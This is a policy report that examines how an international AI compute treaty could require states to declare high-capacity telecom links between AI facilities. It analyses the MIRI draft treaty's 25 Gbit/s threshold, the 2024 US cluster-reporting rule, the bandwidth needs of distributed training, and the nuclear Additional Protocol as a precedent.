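# Declaration duties for telecom operators under an international AI compute agreement

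## Links between AI sites and the firms that control them

An international AI compute agreement is a treaty under which states would limit the computing power anyone can use to train the most capable AI models. No such treaty is in force, but researchers and advocacy groups have proposed several. Most of the proposals would control the specialized chips used for training and the buildings that house them. An AI facility is a site that holds enough of these chips to fall under the agreement.

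Declaration duties for telecom operators would extend an international AI compute agreement to the networks connecting AI facilities. A state would have to report the high-capacity links between these facilities, using information from the companies that supply the links. These companies include carriers, which sell transmission over a telecom network, and fiber owners, which own the strands whether or not they send signals over them. The case for the duty rests on a weakness in any rule that counts chips one site at a time.

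### Why a limit on one site can fail

If an agreement caps each site at the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of account), a developer who wants 50,000 can build six sites of 9,000 each, connect them with fiber, and train one model across all six. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes the usual method, data-parallel training, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the copies then exchange updates to stay in step. The chips sit idle until the exchange finishes, so this method needs fast links for the six sites to perform close to a single machine of 54,000. Some newer methods exchange so little data that slow links are enough.

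Companies already train AI models across multiple sites. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, though neither company has published the distances involved. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network that connects data centers in the two places so that they can work on one training job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts them roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft connected the sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, as its *Infinite scale* (2025) explains. The same engineering would also work for a developer trying to evade a treaty.

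One remedy is to lower the cap until it covers small sites too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the reduction would have to be substantial. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the threshold falls. If inspectors know which sites are linked by fiber, the cap can instead stay at a size they can enforce, with linked sites counted together.

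Chip counts alone do not allow that addition. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. A full registry of chip locations would close that gap but would not show which buildings can work as one. Link records provide direct evidence of that. They might also expose an undeclared building, since a very fast connection into an ordinary warehouse gives an inspector a reason to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight existing proposals into categories. Those for finding hidden capacity include satellites, power monitoring and whistleblowers, but none covers the records of carriers or fiber owners.

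A link is weaker evidence than a chip, though, because high capacity shows only that two sites could train a model together. Cloud companies use the same fiber to copy files, carry video and answer users' queries. Mauldin (2026), in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, a market analysis from the research firm TeleGeography, finds that AI traffic cannot be separated from the rest on international routes, where cloud, content and AI companies accounted for 75% of the capacity in use in 2025. An agreement that treated every fast link as a violation would put most of the internet industry in breach.

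### From one server hall to the other

A circuit is a communication path between two end points with a stated capacity, measured in Gbit/s (billions of bits per second). Several parties handle a circuit between two AI facilities, and few of the people involved know its capacity.

The link begins in the server hall, where switches gather traffic from the chips and pass it to routers that connect to outside networks. The company that runs the computers normally owns these routers, and its engineers know the speed of every port. The outside cable comes up through a duct and ends at a panel in an entry room. A cloud company owns this room on a campus it built for itself, but in a shared building the landlord owns it and can tell whose cables come in and how many strands each one holds.

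Inside the building, a short patch cable called the cross-connect joins the customer's equipment to strands on the panel. In a shared building, the landlord usually installs the cable, bills for it and records which two parties it joins. The landlord can therefore confirm that a connection exists, but can say little about its capacity, because the same cable can carry 10 Gbit/s or several thousand.

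Outside the site, the link follows a fiber route, where one cable can hold many strands. Zayo, a large American fiber owner, lays at least 1,728 on its popular routes, its chief executive said in Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new 'monster' customer*. A long path may run over several owners' cables, spliced end to end. Each owner knows the length and strand count of its own stretch but may not know where the whole path ends. On long routes, the light needs amplifiers about every 80 to 100 kilometers. The fiber owner often rents out the huts that house them, in which case it knows at least that someone is using the strands.

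Transmission equipment sets the capacity of a fiber pair. Terminals at each end turn data into light and send many wavelengths down the pair, with one strand for each direction. The capacity is the number of wavelengths multiplied by the rate of each, so 64 wavelengths at 400 Gbit/s make 25,600 Gbit/s. A single one of those wavelengths runs at 16 times the 25 Gbit/s threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty. Switching to terminals that send 800 Gbit/s per wavelength can raise capacity without changing the fiber. Whoever runs the terminals therefore knows the capacity, while a fiber owner who does not run them can only guess it from the strand count.

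The same sequence repeats in reverse at the far end, possibly with a different landlord, fiber owner and government. A carrier that hands the traffic to a second carrier partway may not know which building the traffic ends in. The customer has routers at both ends and is often the only party that knows the whole path.

### Lit service, dark fiber and private fiber

Who runs the terminals depends on what the customer bought. With a lit service, the carrier sells transmission at a stated capacity over equipment it runs. With dark fiber, the customer gets bare strands and attaches its own equipment. Verizon (2026) told investors on a July earnings call that it sells both, because some customers want to handle the electronics and others want Verizon to do it. This makes a large difference to a declaration, because dark fiber gives the customer direct control of line rates (IEEE ComSoc, *Verizon's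 $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*, 2026). The customer therefore sets the capacity and can change it without telling the supplier.

Customers can also buy a long-term right to use particular fiber strands, called an indefeasible right of use. The buyer commonly pays much of the price upfront for a term that may run 20 years or more, and treats the strands almost as its own property. The fiber owner keeps legal title and usually repairs the cable. Finally, a cloud company can own the fiber outright.

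| Arrangement | Who owns the strands | Who runs the terminals | Who knows the capacity | What a duty on licensed carriers would bring in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit service | The carrier, or a fiber owner that supplies it | The carrier | Carrier and customer | End points and capacity |
| Leased dark fiber | A carrier or other fiber owner | The customer | The customer | End points and strand count, if the supplier is a licensed carrier |
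| Long-term right to use strands | The fiber owner keeps title | The customer | The customer | At most, the original sale |
| Fiber that a cloud company owns | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | Nothing |

Telecom licensing developed around companies that sell communication to others. Rules differ by country, and some states also require permits for private networks, but a duty that applies only to licensed carriers is tied to the sale of a service and largely does not cover long-term rights to use fiber. The seller of those rights may be a railway or a power utility that laid spare strands along its lines and holds no carrier license. If the seller is a carrier, it has a contract that may be fifteen years old, and it cannot see what equipment is now on the strands. The duty also does not cover fiber that a cloud company owns, because nothing is sold.

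A declaration duty on carriers alone would miss much of the fiber held by the companies best able to train a frontier model. Some of Microsoft's dedicated AI fiber is new, but Microsoft acquired other strands years ago and repurposed them. A carrier that reported only its current sales would have had nothing to report when Microsoft switched that fiber to AI work. Google's own network has more than two million miles of lit fiber, according to a commentary reproduced by IEEE ComSoc, and Mauldin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as building private networks between their critical data centers. To cover capacity, the duty has to apply to whoever runs the terminals, with the fiber owner as a second source.

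### What the companies disclose

Public announcements are a poor substitute for declarations. On November 3, 2025, Verizon announced that it would build new long-haul, high-capacity fiber routes between data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In the announcement, Scott Lawrence, Verizon's chief product officer, presented the deal as a response to the demands of AI workloads, and Prasad Kalyanaraman, who heads infrastructure at AWS, linked it to customers' AI applications. Lawrence gave a little more detail in an interview for *Verizon, AWS build fiber for the 'exponential growth of AI'* (Sbeglia Nin, 2025), saying that the build consists of several segments and connects data centers across multiple regions.

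Verizon and AWS did not disclose the price, according to Sriram's Reuters report, *Verizon, AWS expand tie up with new fiber network*. Verizon's announcement also omits the end points, the number of strands and the capacity. It does not specify whether AWS will get lit service or dark fiber, or who will own the strands. What Verizon could contribute to a declaration depends on the type of service. Verizon can supply the capacity of every circuit if the service is lit, but if AWS takes dark fiber, Verizon can supply the routes and the strand count, and only AWS can supply the rest.

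Verizon's later deal with Google is clearer about who controls the capacity. Verizon said in July 2026 that Google will pay more than $1 billion to connect its data centers over Verizon's dark fiber. This leaves Google in control of the capacity. Much else is unclear, even to analysts who cover Verizon. In Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers* (2026), one analyst could not tell whether Verizon was building new routes or reselling existing capacity, and another noted that the contracts run for unknown periods.

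Zayo's agreement with Nvidia follows the same pattern. Zayo has said the build will cover more than 8,000 miles of long-haul fiber, with six new routes, but declined to tell Fierce Network what it will cost or how much Nvidia is investing. When Zayo first announced the project in April 2026, it did not name the customer.

### What a declaration is and who makes it

A declaration is a state's formal report of required facts to a treaty body, the international organization that receives and checks such reports. A treaty would set the declaration's contents, units and deadline in advance, whereas Verizon chose what to put in its press release. A state that filed a false declaration would breach the treaty.

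A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. If a state declares 40 circuits, the declaration is correct if each one runs between the stated end points at the stated capacity, and complete if the state has left no circuit out. Inspectors can test correctness by choosing a circuit from the list and examining the terminals at both ends. Completeness is harder to test because nothing on the list leads to an omitted circuit. Inspectors need other evidence, such as a landlord's cross-connect records or a report from the company at the other end. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with undeclared material, which led to the Additional Protocol and its wider reporting requirements for states. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar division for AI chips. They expect most existing capacity to enter an agreement through declarations, and they assign whatever stays hidden to detection.

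The state makes the declaration because it is the party to the treaty. Treaties are agreements among states, and sometimes international organizations, and normally bind only those that join. A company such as Verizon cannot join, so a government that does must put the duty on companies through statute, regulation or license conditions, then collect the facts and pass them on. A carrier that lies to the regulator faces a penalty at home, while the state answers to the other parties for the declaration. The state can enforce the duty only where it has authority, and a circuit may cross a border or run over fiber strands that a foreign company owns. In some countries, the government also owns the carrier it would have to police.

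An agreement that covered circuits would have to specify which circuits are large enough to declare, and whether declarations should give the number of strands, the installed capacity or both. It would also have to specify who must declare them, because the supplier of a link and the company that knows its capacity are often different firms, sometimes under different governments. Finally, it would have to establish how the treaty body would check the declarations and, above all, how it would find undeclared circuits.

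## The 2025 MIRI draft treaty and its 25 Gbit/s threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It uses network capacity to decide which chips to count together. The treaty would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform) and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already completed. A Coalition Technical Body would receive the declarations and coordinate inspections.

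Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training runs without knowing where the chips are. The draft therefore requires each state to bring every covered chip cluster into a facility that it has declared and opened to monitoring. A covered chip cluster is a group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a group of chips below the threshold could complete a prohibited run only very slowly. The calculation assumes that the group is not connected to others. If its owner can connect it to a dozen more, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take only a couple of months, so the definition of a cluster includes a rule about networks.

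### When chips count as one cluster

Under Article II(16), chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them "to perform workloads together".

Under the location rule, servers in the same building count as one cluster, whatever cables run between them. Three servers with eight H100s each, one of the draft's own examples, are therefore a covered cluster if they share a building. The bandwidth rule matters mainly between buildings. Suppose a company keeps two eight-chip servers in each of two cities. Each pair has exactly 16 chips, so neither exceeds the limit. If the company connects the two pairs with a 100 Gbit/s circuit, the four servers become one cluster of 32 chips, which the state must bring into declared facilities.

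Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s as a compromise. They wanted a threshold above the speed of internet connections outside data centers, so that private individuals would not accidentally break the rule, but low enough to make it hard to spread a training run over many small groups of chips. In their notes, they do not derive the figure from the amount of data that training moves.

The threshold applies to the sum of the bandwidth between machines, so a developer cannot escape the rule by replacing one large circuit with ten small ones. But the sum also grows with the number of machines. A hundred offices, each with a small AI server and a 1 Gbit/s link to the next office, would exceed 25 Gbit/s even though no two of them could exchange data quickly. It is also unclear whether the sum includes bandwidth between servers that can reach each other through fast public internet connections,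 without a dedicated circuit. A treaty annex would have to specify which links count.

The rule on joint work sets no capacity threshold. Two groups of chips that train one model together are a covered cluster even if the link between them is slower than 25 Gbit/s. Joint work over a slow link is harder to prove, however, because it shows up only in the software and the traffic. With a fast circuit, an inspector can find the contracts, ports and terminals before anyone starts training.

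Article V(2) lets a state leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, provided that nobody combines or networks them into a covered cluster, moves them between sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. States must also make reasonable efforts to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips. The exemption depends on how the chips are networked, but this monitoring duty does not mention circuits. A government could examine every chip invoice, argue that it had made reasonable efforts, and still not know which exempt groups were connected by fiber.

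### What the state reports

Article V(5) requires each state to submit a register of its covered chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and their "associated interconnects". The state must update it at least every 90 days.

The entry on interconnects is the closest the draft comes to a circuit declaration, but it is loose. The article on definitions does not define "interconnect", which engineers mostly use for the links among chips inside a cluster. A state could therefore list the cabling in each server hall, omit the fiber between two campuses, and believe in good faith that it had complied. Article V(5) also does not require states to declare a link's end points or capacity. Without those details, a treaty body could not distinguish a backup line from a connection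 built for training.

Chip transfers also become known sooner than circuit changes. A state must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer. New circuits and upgrades need no notice, although a customer with dark fiber can multiply the capacity by changing the terminals. Such changes would appear in the next register, up to 90 days later, if at all.

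The 120-day deadline is optimistic for the smallest clusters. In an appendix on locating chips, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find all clusters above 100 H100-equivalents by day 100, but to find those between 16 and 100 only over the course of two years. A cluster made up of several small groups of chips linked by a circuit would probably be among the last registered.

Anyone with a cluster above the limit must declare it to the domestic authorities, and the state then reports to the technical body. Carriers and fiber owners have no duty under these provisions. The appendix sets out eleven methods for finding chips, including satellite images, power monitoring and sting operations, but none of them uses carriers' records. It also suggests interviewing people such as data center operators, hardware vendors and cooling technicians.

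Two other provisions could involve carriers indirectly. Article V(4) gives inspectors access to relevant records while a state is consolidating its chips. Those might include a carrier's circuit records if domestic law lets the government obtain them. Article X protects whistleblowers, including suppliers, who report undeclared data centers or attempts to evade verification. It would protect a carrier's engineer who reported a suspicious circuit, but it would not require anyone at the carrier to look for one.

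### Installed capacity or traffic

The draft does not specify whether its 25 Gbit/s threshold refers to the most that a link can carry or the traffic that actually passes over it. Installed capacity is the more natural reading, because Article II(16) treats bandwidth as something the chips have and the notes compare it with internet connections, which people usually describe by their top speed. But traffic also matters under Article VII, which allows the technical body to measure networking at declared sites and to restrict the bandwidth between chips so that inspectors can tell training from inference (the use of a finished model to answer requests).

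Whether the threshold applies to installed capacity or average traffic changes the result for the same link. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two servers connected by a 100 Gbit/s link. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second on average, which is 8 Gbit/s. Inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. The link's installed capacity is four times the 25 Gbit/s threshold, but its average traffic was only about a third of the threshold even during training, which the treaty is meant to control.

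Installed capacity is a better measure for a declaration than traffic. An inspector can check it by looking at the terminals, and it does not change from hour to hour. A traffic rule would need to specify an averaging period, because training sends data in bursts. It would also require someone to monitor what customers send. The drawback of using installed capacity is that idle lines and ordinary business circuits also count.

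The gap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured is more useful inside a monitored facility, where inspectors can observe the links between servers directly. On a circuit between two cities, other traffic would make the gap harder to see.

### The US reporting rule proposed in 2024

The United States also came close to adopting a network threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for reports to the government on large computing clusters and provisionally set the threshold for their internal networks at 100 Gbit/s. The Commerce Department's draft regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), raised it to 300 Gbit/s, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted.

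Another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, quotes the definition of a cluster as a set of machines "transitively connected by data center networking" above 300 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training. "Transitively" means that if machine A connects to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a direct link from A to C. A company that acquired, developed or came into possession of such a cluster would have had to notify the bureau every quarter.

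The American rule was aimed at much larger installations. At the MIRI draft's conversion rate of 990 trillion operations per second for one H100, its threshold of 10^20 operations per second is about 101,000 H100s, or more than 6,000 times the draft's limit of 16. Its network threshold of 300 Gbit/s is only 12 times the draft's 25 Gbit/s. The American rule and the draft also combine the network and computing conditions differently. The American rule required both, so two halves of a very large cluster would have counted separately if the link between them was slower than 300 Gbit/s. Under the MIRI draft, each half would be a covered cluster whatever the speed of the link.

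One advantage of the American definition is that it specifies a theoretical maximum, which makes clear that computing power means what the machines could do, not what they are doing. Adding "theoretical maximum" to a network figure would make clear that it refers to installed capacity. However, the definition is no clearer than MIRI's on circuits between sites. The passage Steptoe quotes does not require the machines to share a building, but "data center networking" could easily be read as the network within one, which would exclude a carrier's line between cities. The American reporting duty also fell on the company with the computers, so carriers had nothing to report.

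The rule never took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted comments until October 11, 2024. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the executive order remained in effect only until January 2025. The bureau had not issued a final version by then, so there is no record of how companies would have measured 300 Gbit/s or how many clusters they would have reported.

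### How much capacity training needs

Whether 25, 100 or 300 Gbit/s is a sensible threshold depends on how much data a training run has to move between sites. In data-parallel training, the sites exchange an update at every step that contains roughly one number for each parameter (an adjustable value in the model), so training a model with twice as many parameters requires moving twice as much data.

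Low-communication training reduces the amount of data that groups of chips exchange. In DiLoCo, a method Google researchers introduced in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contacting the others. It then sends the difference between its current parameters and the ones it started from. The system averages these differences and uses the result to update the shared model. If the groups synchronize every 24 steps, they send about a twenty-fourth of the data they would send by synchronizing at every step. A later version divides the model into pieces and sends them in turn, so the traffic does not arrive in one large burst.

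The newest version, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026), removed the need for the groups to wait for each other. A central program merges the pieces as they arrive and leaves out any group that is slow or has broken down until it recovers. The team at Google mainly wanted to make training less vulnerable to hardware failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent breakdowns, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of the available time on useful work, compared with 58% for a data-parallel system that could also drop faulty chips. This matters for a treaty because it gives companies a reason to adopt low-communication training even when they have plenty of fiber. If they do, light traffic between two sites would not be a sign that they are trying to hide something.

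Douillard and colleagues also simulated how much capacity a 5-billion-parameter model needs between data centers to reach a given compute utilization, the share of time the chips spend calculating rather than communicating. To reach 50% with two data centers and one-second steps, data-parallel training needs 49 Gbit/s and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.58 Gbit/s. Five-second steps leave more time to send the same data, so the figures fall to 9.5 and 0.12 Gbit/s.

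Higher efficiency requires faster links. At 90% utilization and one-second steps, data-parallel training needs 104 Gbit/s and the new method 1.7. More sites also raise the requirement, by a factor of 2(n − 1)/n for n data centers, which is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight. The required capacity can therefore be approximated as

capacity = c × N × [2(n − 1)/n] ÷ T

where N is the number of parameters in billions, T is the length of a step in seconds, and c depends on the training method and the utilization. At 50%, the one-second results give a c of 9.8 for data-parallel training and 0.116 for Decoupled DiLoCo.

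Five billion parameters is small for a modern language model, so the table scales the simulated figures up in proportion to model size, for two sites at 50% utilization. Douillard and colleagues did not publish the rows for 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters, which are this report's extrapolations.

| Parameters | Step length | Data-parallel training (Gbit/s) | Decoupled DiLoCo (Gbit/s) | Basis |
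|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1 second | 49 | 0.58 | Simulation by Douillard and colleagues |
| 5 billion | 5 seconds | 9.5 | 0.12 | Simulation by Douillard and colleagues |
| 100 billion | 1 second | 980 | 12 | Extrapolation |
| 100 billion | 5 seconds | 190 | 2.4 | Extrapolation |
| 1 trillion | 1 second | 9,800 | 116 | Extrapolation |
| 1 trillion | 5 seconds | 1,900 | 24 | Extrapolation |

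The extrapolation is rough. It keeps the step length fixed, but a developer can choose longer steps and so need less capacity. It also depends on Decoupled DiLoCo working as well at a trillion parameters as at the sizes Google tested. In the published comparisons, which go up to 9 billion parameters, models trained this way performed about as well as those from data-parallel training.

Google has also tried the method over real distances. Douillard and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four parts of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight groups in one data center. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, which the team considered unusable.

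They call this comparison somewhat contrived, since they used the minimum bandwidth available and a company planning a large data-parallel run would arrange for more. The experiment is good evidence that the new method works on a network that nobody prepared for it. It does not show that data-parallel training across regions is impractical, and Microsoft's fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta suggests that a company willing to pay for the capacity expects such training to work.

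By the formula above, a 12-billion-parameter run across four sites with one-second steps would need about 2 Gbit/s, less than a tenth of the MIRI threshold. Google's network between those regions very probably has far more capacity than 25 Gbit/s. If so, the sites would count as networked under the installed-capacity reading because of Google's existing network, regardless of what the run required.

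### Which training the threshold would reveal

Conventional training of a very large model across two sites would be easy to detect. At a trillion parameters, data-parallel training needs between 76 and 392 times the 25 Gbit/s threshold. Wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s are common on long routes, and a developer would need 5 of them for five-second training steps and 25 for one-second steps. Someone has to order that capacity or install the terminals for it, so at least one company would have records of it.

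Low-communication training mostly falls below the threshold. At 100 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 12 Gbit/s or less. At a trillion, it would need 116 or 24 Gbit/s, depending on the step length. The first figure is well above the threshold, and the second is below it by less than the rounding in Google's published figure. Douillard and colleagues got comparable results when they sent each value in 4 bits instead of 16, which on the same extrapolation would cut the trillion-parameter figures to about 30 and 6 Gbit/s.

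Even with conventional methods, small models can be trained in data-parallel fashion below the 25 Gbit/s threshold. With five-second steps, a 5-billion-parameter model reaches 95% utilization at 23 Gbit/s. This is less worrying for a treaty aimed at the most capable systems.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Scher and colleagues set it above the speed of connections outside data centers, and a much lower threshold would begin to cover offices and homes that have nothing to do with AI. Rahman concludes that ordinary internet links may be enough for prohibited training and rates traffic monitoring as ineffective against it.

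The case for raising the threshold is stronger. The table's data-parallel figures for models of 100 billion parameters or more are all at least 190 Gbit/s, so a threshold of 100 Gbit/s, as in Executive Order 14110, would catch the same conventional runs as 25 Gbit/s. It would also spare states from declaring the many business circuits between 25 and 100 Gbit/s. At 300 Gbit/s, as in the proposed rule, a 100-billion-parameter run with five-second steps would fall below the threshold. These comparisons assume two sites at 50% utilization, and a developer who accepted slower training could use less bandwidth. Still, they suggest that a 25 Gbit/s threshold adds paperwork but little detection.

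The MIRI draft has other defenses against low-communication training. Article VIII restricts research into distributed methods that would allow development outside monitored facilities, which could well cover further work on Decoupled DiLoCo. But Google has already published the method, and a ban on new research would not stop anyone from using it. The rule on joint work makes such use a violation if the combined chips exceed the limit. Inspectors would have to rely on chip records, whistleblowers and visits to discover the violation.

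A capacity threshold would therefore reveal links that could support conventional data-parallel training of large models, but it would not reveal most low-communication training. The draft treaty allows for some adjustment, since the technical body may propose changes to the definitions as methods improve. However, no threshold would make capacity a reliable sign of low-communication training.

### Whether to track chips or sites

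If the best-hidden training needs little fiber, a treaty might do better to focus on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Aaron Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart before he co-wrote the draft treaty, argues for this focus. The paper compares chips with data centers, but most of its reasoning also applies to circuits.

They doubt that inspectors could reliably find the data centers that matter. Distributed training lets many small sites work as one, so a site with 5,000 chips may be a concern. Running 5,000 H100s takes only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. Around 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so such a cluster could operate in many existing buildings without standing out. Detection also gets harder over time, because chips deliver about 1.6 times as much performance per watt each year.

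Scher and Thiergart also consider chips a more precise target than buildings. More than 80% of data center power goes to non-AI uses, so a rule about buildings would send inspectors to many sites with no AI chips. Some of those sites house classified government networks, and states would resist opening them to inspection. Inspectors who did get in would still have to count chips.

Finally, the supply of chips is easier to control. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and a treaty body could follow each chip from the plant to where it is installed. Scher and Thiergart think an agreement would benefit from both tracking chips and monitoring sites. They think watching data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, since companies are less able to hide what they do than a government would be.

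Circuits do poorly on two of these counts, because they are further removed from AI than data centers are and far more companies own fiber than make advanced chips. They do better on detection. Two 6-megawatt sites may look unremarkable from above, but a connection of several thousand Gbit/s between them would stand out, and a list of power consumers would not show that connection.

The main argument for including carriers is that they would be a second reporter that does not own the chips. Under the MIRI draft, information about both a cluster and its interconnects originally comes from the chip owner. If the owner omits a site and the link to it, nothing else in the register would reveal the omission. A carrier has its own orders, invoices and port assignments for the same link. It keeps these records to bill its customer, and it has less reason than the owner to conceal what the customer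 does with its chips.

The draft treaty already relies on this kind of comparison for chips. Scher and colleagues propose that authorities check declared clusters against several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Carriers' records could be used to check interconnects in the same way, if the treaty provided for matching the two reports. They might also help locate chips that can no longer be traced through sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and tracking chips from the plant onward will not find those by itself. If their current owners connect them at high capacity, whoever supplies the fiber may have a record of the connection.

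The argument has limits. A company that runs its own terminals over its own fiber has no separate carrier whose report could contradict its own. If one government controls both the chip owner and the carrier, it can make their reports agree. A carrier can also accurately report a small circuit that neither it nor the treaty body has any reason to connect with AI.

How much carriers' reports would add depends on how an agreement treats small sites. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. If states achieved that, inspectors would already be present at almost every site worth connecting, and circuit records would mostly help them decide which sites to examine together. If an agreement instead left sites of up to 10,000 H100s unmonitored, the circuits between them might be the first evidence that several were operating as a single cluster.

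## The nuclear Additional Protocol: what states declare and when

Nuclear inspections are the closest precedent for testing whether a state has declared everything it should. States report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check the reports. Before the 1990s, the inspectors concentrated on declared material. Iraq accepted their visits while running a secret weapons program elsewhere, which was discovered in 1991. North Korea also concealed nuclear activities. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) traces the later reforms largely to these two cases.

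The IAEA soon reached the limits of its legal authority. Its agreements with states covered nuclear material, but a secret program also needs factories, special equipment and research that can advance far before any uranium arrives. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the debate from meeting records. In 1995, Spain wanted to read the existing agreements in light of their purpose, which would have let the IAEA ask for more, while Egypt preferred a restrictive reading. The IAEA's staff replied that the agency needed something more stable than voluntary reporting, because states could withdraw their permission. A committee of governments drafted the new instrument between July 1996 and April 1997, and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved it on May 15, 1997.

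The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* is the template for each state's Additional Protocol. A state whose safeguards agreement covers all its nuclear material must accept every measure in the template if it concludes a protocol. Nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept, and China has accepted only a limited set. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints the Model Protocol in a briefing book.

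### Buildings on a site

Article 2 lists what a state must report. Under Article 2.a.(iii), the state must provide a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including the building's use and, if the use does not make them obvious, its contents. The IAEA's non-binding *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) also suggest giving each building's number of floors and floor area. Their sample declaration, for a research center in the fictional country of Ruritania, includes a cafeteria, a visitor center and four security gates.

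Listing every building on a site, even the cafeteria, makes the declaration easier to check. If an inspection or a satellite image shows a building that is not on the map, the declaration is incomplete, whatever the building contains. This works because a site has a boundary, but the state draws that boundary itself and could draw it to exclude a building it wants to hide. The guidelines therefore recommend that the state explain any boundary that appears to have been moved to exclude a building. Ruritania leaves out three former uranium research buildings and explains that it has sold them to private companies.

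### Factories, exports and imports

Article 2.a.(iv) extends the declaration to places that may never hold nuclear material. The state must describe the scale of operations at each location where an activity listed in Annex I takes place. The annex has 15 entries, including manufacturing centrifuge rotor tubes, heavy water and reactor control rods, and building hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control). The duty covers private factories as well as state-owned ones.

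A description normally includes the factory's capacity and how much of it was in use. In the Ruritanian example, a private company can make about 1,000 tonnes of nuclear-grade graphite a year and runs at about 60% of capacity. The state declares the factory even though all but about 10 tonnes goes to non-nuclear customers. A state does not have to declare that it could make an item if nobody there is making it.

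A separate list, Annex II, covers exports of specialized equipment and non-nuclear materials such as graphite. Under Article 2.a.(ix), the exporting state reports what it sent, how much, when, and where the customer in the receiving state intends to use it. According to the IAEA guidelines, a state with no such exports in a quarter still files a declaration that reads "Nothing to declare", so a government would have to make a false statement to conceal an export.

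The importing state must confirm an export if the IAEA asks, but it does not report imports routinely. The IAEA sends it the exporter's description of the item, the quantity and the intended location, and asks for the date of arrival. If the goods never arrived, the importing state enters "not received". This gives the IAEA a second source on a transfer that one government might have misreported.

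The check has two weaknesses. The importing state sees the exporter's details before it answers, so it can repeat them instead of consulting its own records. The IAEA also needs an export report to start from, so if the exporting state omits a shipment, the importing state has nothing to confirm.

### Private research and places outside a site

The state "shall provide" the information described so far. Article 2.b requires only "every reasonable effort" to provide two kinds of information that a government may not have.

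A state must try to report private research that uses no nuclear material if it concerns enrichment, the reprocessing of nuclear fuel or the processing of certain radioactive waste. Research counts as private if the government does not fund, specifically authorize or control it. If the government does any of these, the state must report the research under Article 2.a.(i), which covers more of the nuclear industry, including reactors and fuel fabrication. The state therefore has a weaker duty to report a private laboratory's work on enrichment than a government laboratory's work on reactor fuel, although enrichment is much closer to a weapon.

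Article 2.b.(ii) also applies the lower standard to places outside a site. If the IAEA thinks activities at a location might be functionally related to a site, it can ask what happens there and who is responsible. The guidelines' examples include a machine-tool workshop 2.4 kilometers from the Ruritanian research center and two warehouses where the state railway stores heavy transport casks. The IAEA has to name the location itself, so it needs a reason to suspect the place before it can use the clause.

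Under Article 2.c, the IAEA can ask a state to expand on or clarify anything in its declarations. Inspectors routinely make these requests, which can settle a question without a visit.

### When the declarations are due

Article 3 sets most of the deadlines.

| Information | Deadline |
|---|---|
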